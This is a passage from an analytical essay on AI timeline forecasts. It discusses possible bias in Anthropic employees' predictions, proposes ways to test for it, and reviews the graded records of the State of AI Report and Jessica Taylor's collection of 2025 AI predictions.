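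Labs also attract and choose people who already expect fast progress. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) summarizes a Washington Post investigation that found Anthropic gave even candidates for back-office jobs a "culture interview". One hiring manager described it to a rejected candidate as a bit of an "are you ready for the cult" interview.

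Once inside, employees hear the same ideas again and again. Amodei writes them essays and long memos, and gives a talk to the whole company twice a month. The Post's sources said that people there treat the arrival of AI that supersedes humans as inevitable. When people share their sources, a large survey contains much less information than its size suggests. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of *ρ*, then the average of *n* answers is worth only as much as

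*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, Anthropic's 1,334 respondents are worth about ten. The same applies to any panel whose members read the same blogs.

Money is the remaining possible source of bias. Anthropic's market value closed at about $1.76 trillion on its first day of trading in November, and later fell closer to $1 trillion. Employees who own shares gain if investors expect rapid progress. But an answer to an internal poll can't move the share price, so any effect would have to come through wishful thinking. The founders also held their beliefs before most of the money arrived. In a 2022 memo, Amodei put the chance that AGI would destroy humanity or permanently stunt it at 20–30%, an estimate unlikely to help promote the company.

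### Telling the explanations apart

Anthropic could investigate the cause of this gap by asking new employees these questions before their first day and again six months later. If they arrive with the same expectations as existing staff, hiring explains the gap. If their forecasts move earlier after they start, the cause is something about working there. The company has many recent recruits to study, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports an investor's estimate that half of its staff have been there for less than about nine months. Comparing new and long-serving staff in the existing poll would be quicker but less reliable, because the early recruits came from a much narrower circle.

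If employees' forecasts change after they join, the cause could still be either the models they use or what they hear at the company. To separate these effects, the company could compare employees who use unreleased models every day with colleagues who hear the same speeches but use only public models. To isolate the effect of money, it could poll contractors who have the same access but no shares.

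METR's unpaid study of Anthropic came close to such a test. METR found that progress had roughly doubled, which favours early access over financial interest as an explanation. The study doesn't rule out selection, because METR's staff also come from a field where many people expect AI to advance quickly. The case of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September over safety, is a smaller piece of evidence of the same kind. He was at a protest against recursive self-improvement on the day the company's shares began trading, so leaving evidently hadn't persuaded him that the technology was far off.

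The most useful test would compare how accurately insiders and outsiders forecast the next six to twelve months. If insiders' early dates for superintelligence come from better evidence, insiders should do better. If the dates come from selective hiring, talk among colleagues or financial interest, insiders should predict events too early about as often on these short-range questions as on long-range ones. Anthropic could publish its employees' probabilities for a few dozen short-range questions alongside an outside panel's, and grade both a year later.

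### The State of AI Report's record

Most predictions about AI are never graded, but the State of AI Report has graded 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, 57% if partials earn half credit and 67% if they earn full credit. For the ten forecasts made in 2025, five of which were partials, the corresponding rates are 20%, 45% and 70%.

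These rates don't show whether the forecasts were good, because the report chooses what to predict. It says it prefers unlikely events, since anyone could score well by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. That is a reasonable defence, but readers can't check how unlikely the events were. A hit rate of 48% would be excellent if well-informed outsiders had given the events an average chance of 20%, but poor if they had given 60%. The report could settle this by collecting outsiders' probabilities on the day it publishes its forecasts.

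It also gives no probabilities of its own. If partials count as misses, a forecaster who had put 50% on each of the 69 events would get a Brier score of 0.25, while one who had put 90% on each would get 0.43, even though both would have the same number of hits and misses. The report's plain wording sounds closer to the 90% forecaster, but its writers' actual confidence is unknown.

The writers also grade their own forecasts. In 2025 they forecast that a Chinese lab would overtake American labs on a major leaderboard. A Chinese model, Kimi K3, took first place on a web development leaderboard in July 2026, and the State of AI Report counted this as a hit while noting that the model didn't lead overall. They also forecast that opposition to data centres would sway some of the elections in November 2026. The report came out before the elections, so they marked this forecast partial without knowing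 the results. Both verdicts are defensible, but a stricter grader could have marked the leaderboard forecast a miss and waited a month for the elections before grading the other.

Up to July 2026, forecasts about industry, such as products and adoption, scored 75% with half credit, while those about investment and geopolitics each scored 38%. This is consistent with the view that people close to AI understand the technology better than they understand governments and financial markets. But only four forecasts were about investment, and changing one miss to a hit would raise that score to 63%.

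The writers concluded that most of their failed predictions were wrong about timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, but this took until about 2022. They were also wrong about some outcomes. For example, they expected investment in humanoid robots to decline.

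### Predictions people volunteer

An independent grader assessed most of the entries in Jessica Taylor's yearly collection, *2025 in AI predictions*, which covers 12 predictions about 2025. Nine overestimated AI, one underestimated it, one was partly right and one was right.

Some of the overestimates were very large. One commentator predicted that Manus, a general-purpose agent, would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. Another expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, but the best model scored 37.2%. Other overestimates were small. One forecast said that a model as good as o3 would run on modest hardware by the third quarter of 2025, and Taylor judged that one did so in the fourth. The only fully correct prediction came from Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, who said that no system would manage more than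 four of a list of difficult tasks.

In 2023, Taylor thought that AI in 2025 would still fail at some word puzzles that people find easy, such as writing exactly 20 words with certain words repeated a set number of times. She later marked this prediction false and said she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models.

Respondents to the AI 2025 survey made forecasts about the same year, but they underestimated AI more often than they overestimated it. The difference probably comes from who volunteers a prediction, since AI Digest asked everyone the same questions. Judging builders by their most quoted predictions therefore makes them look more over-optimistic than a survey of all of them would.
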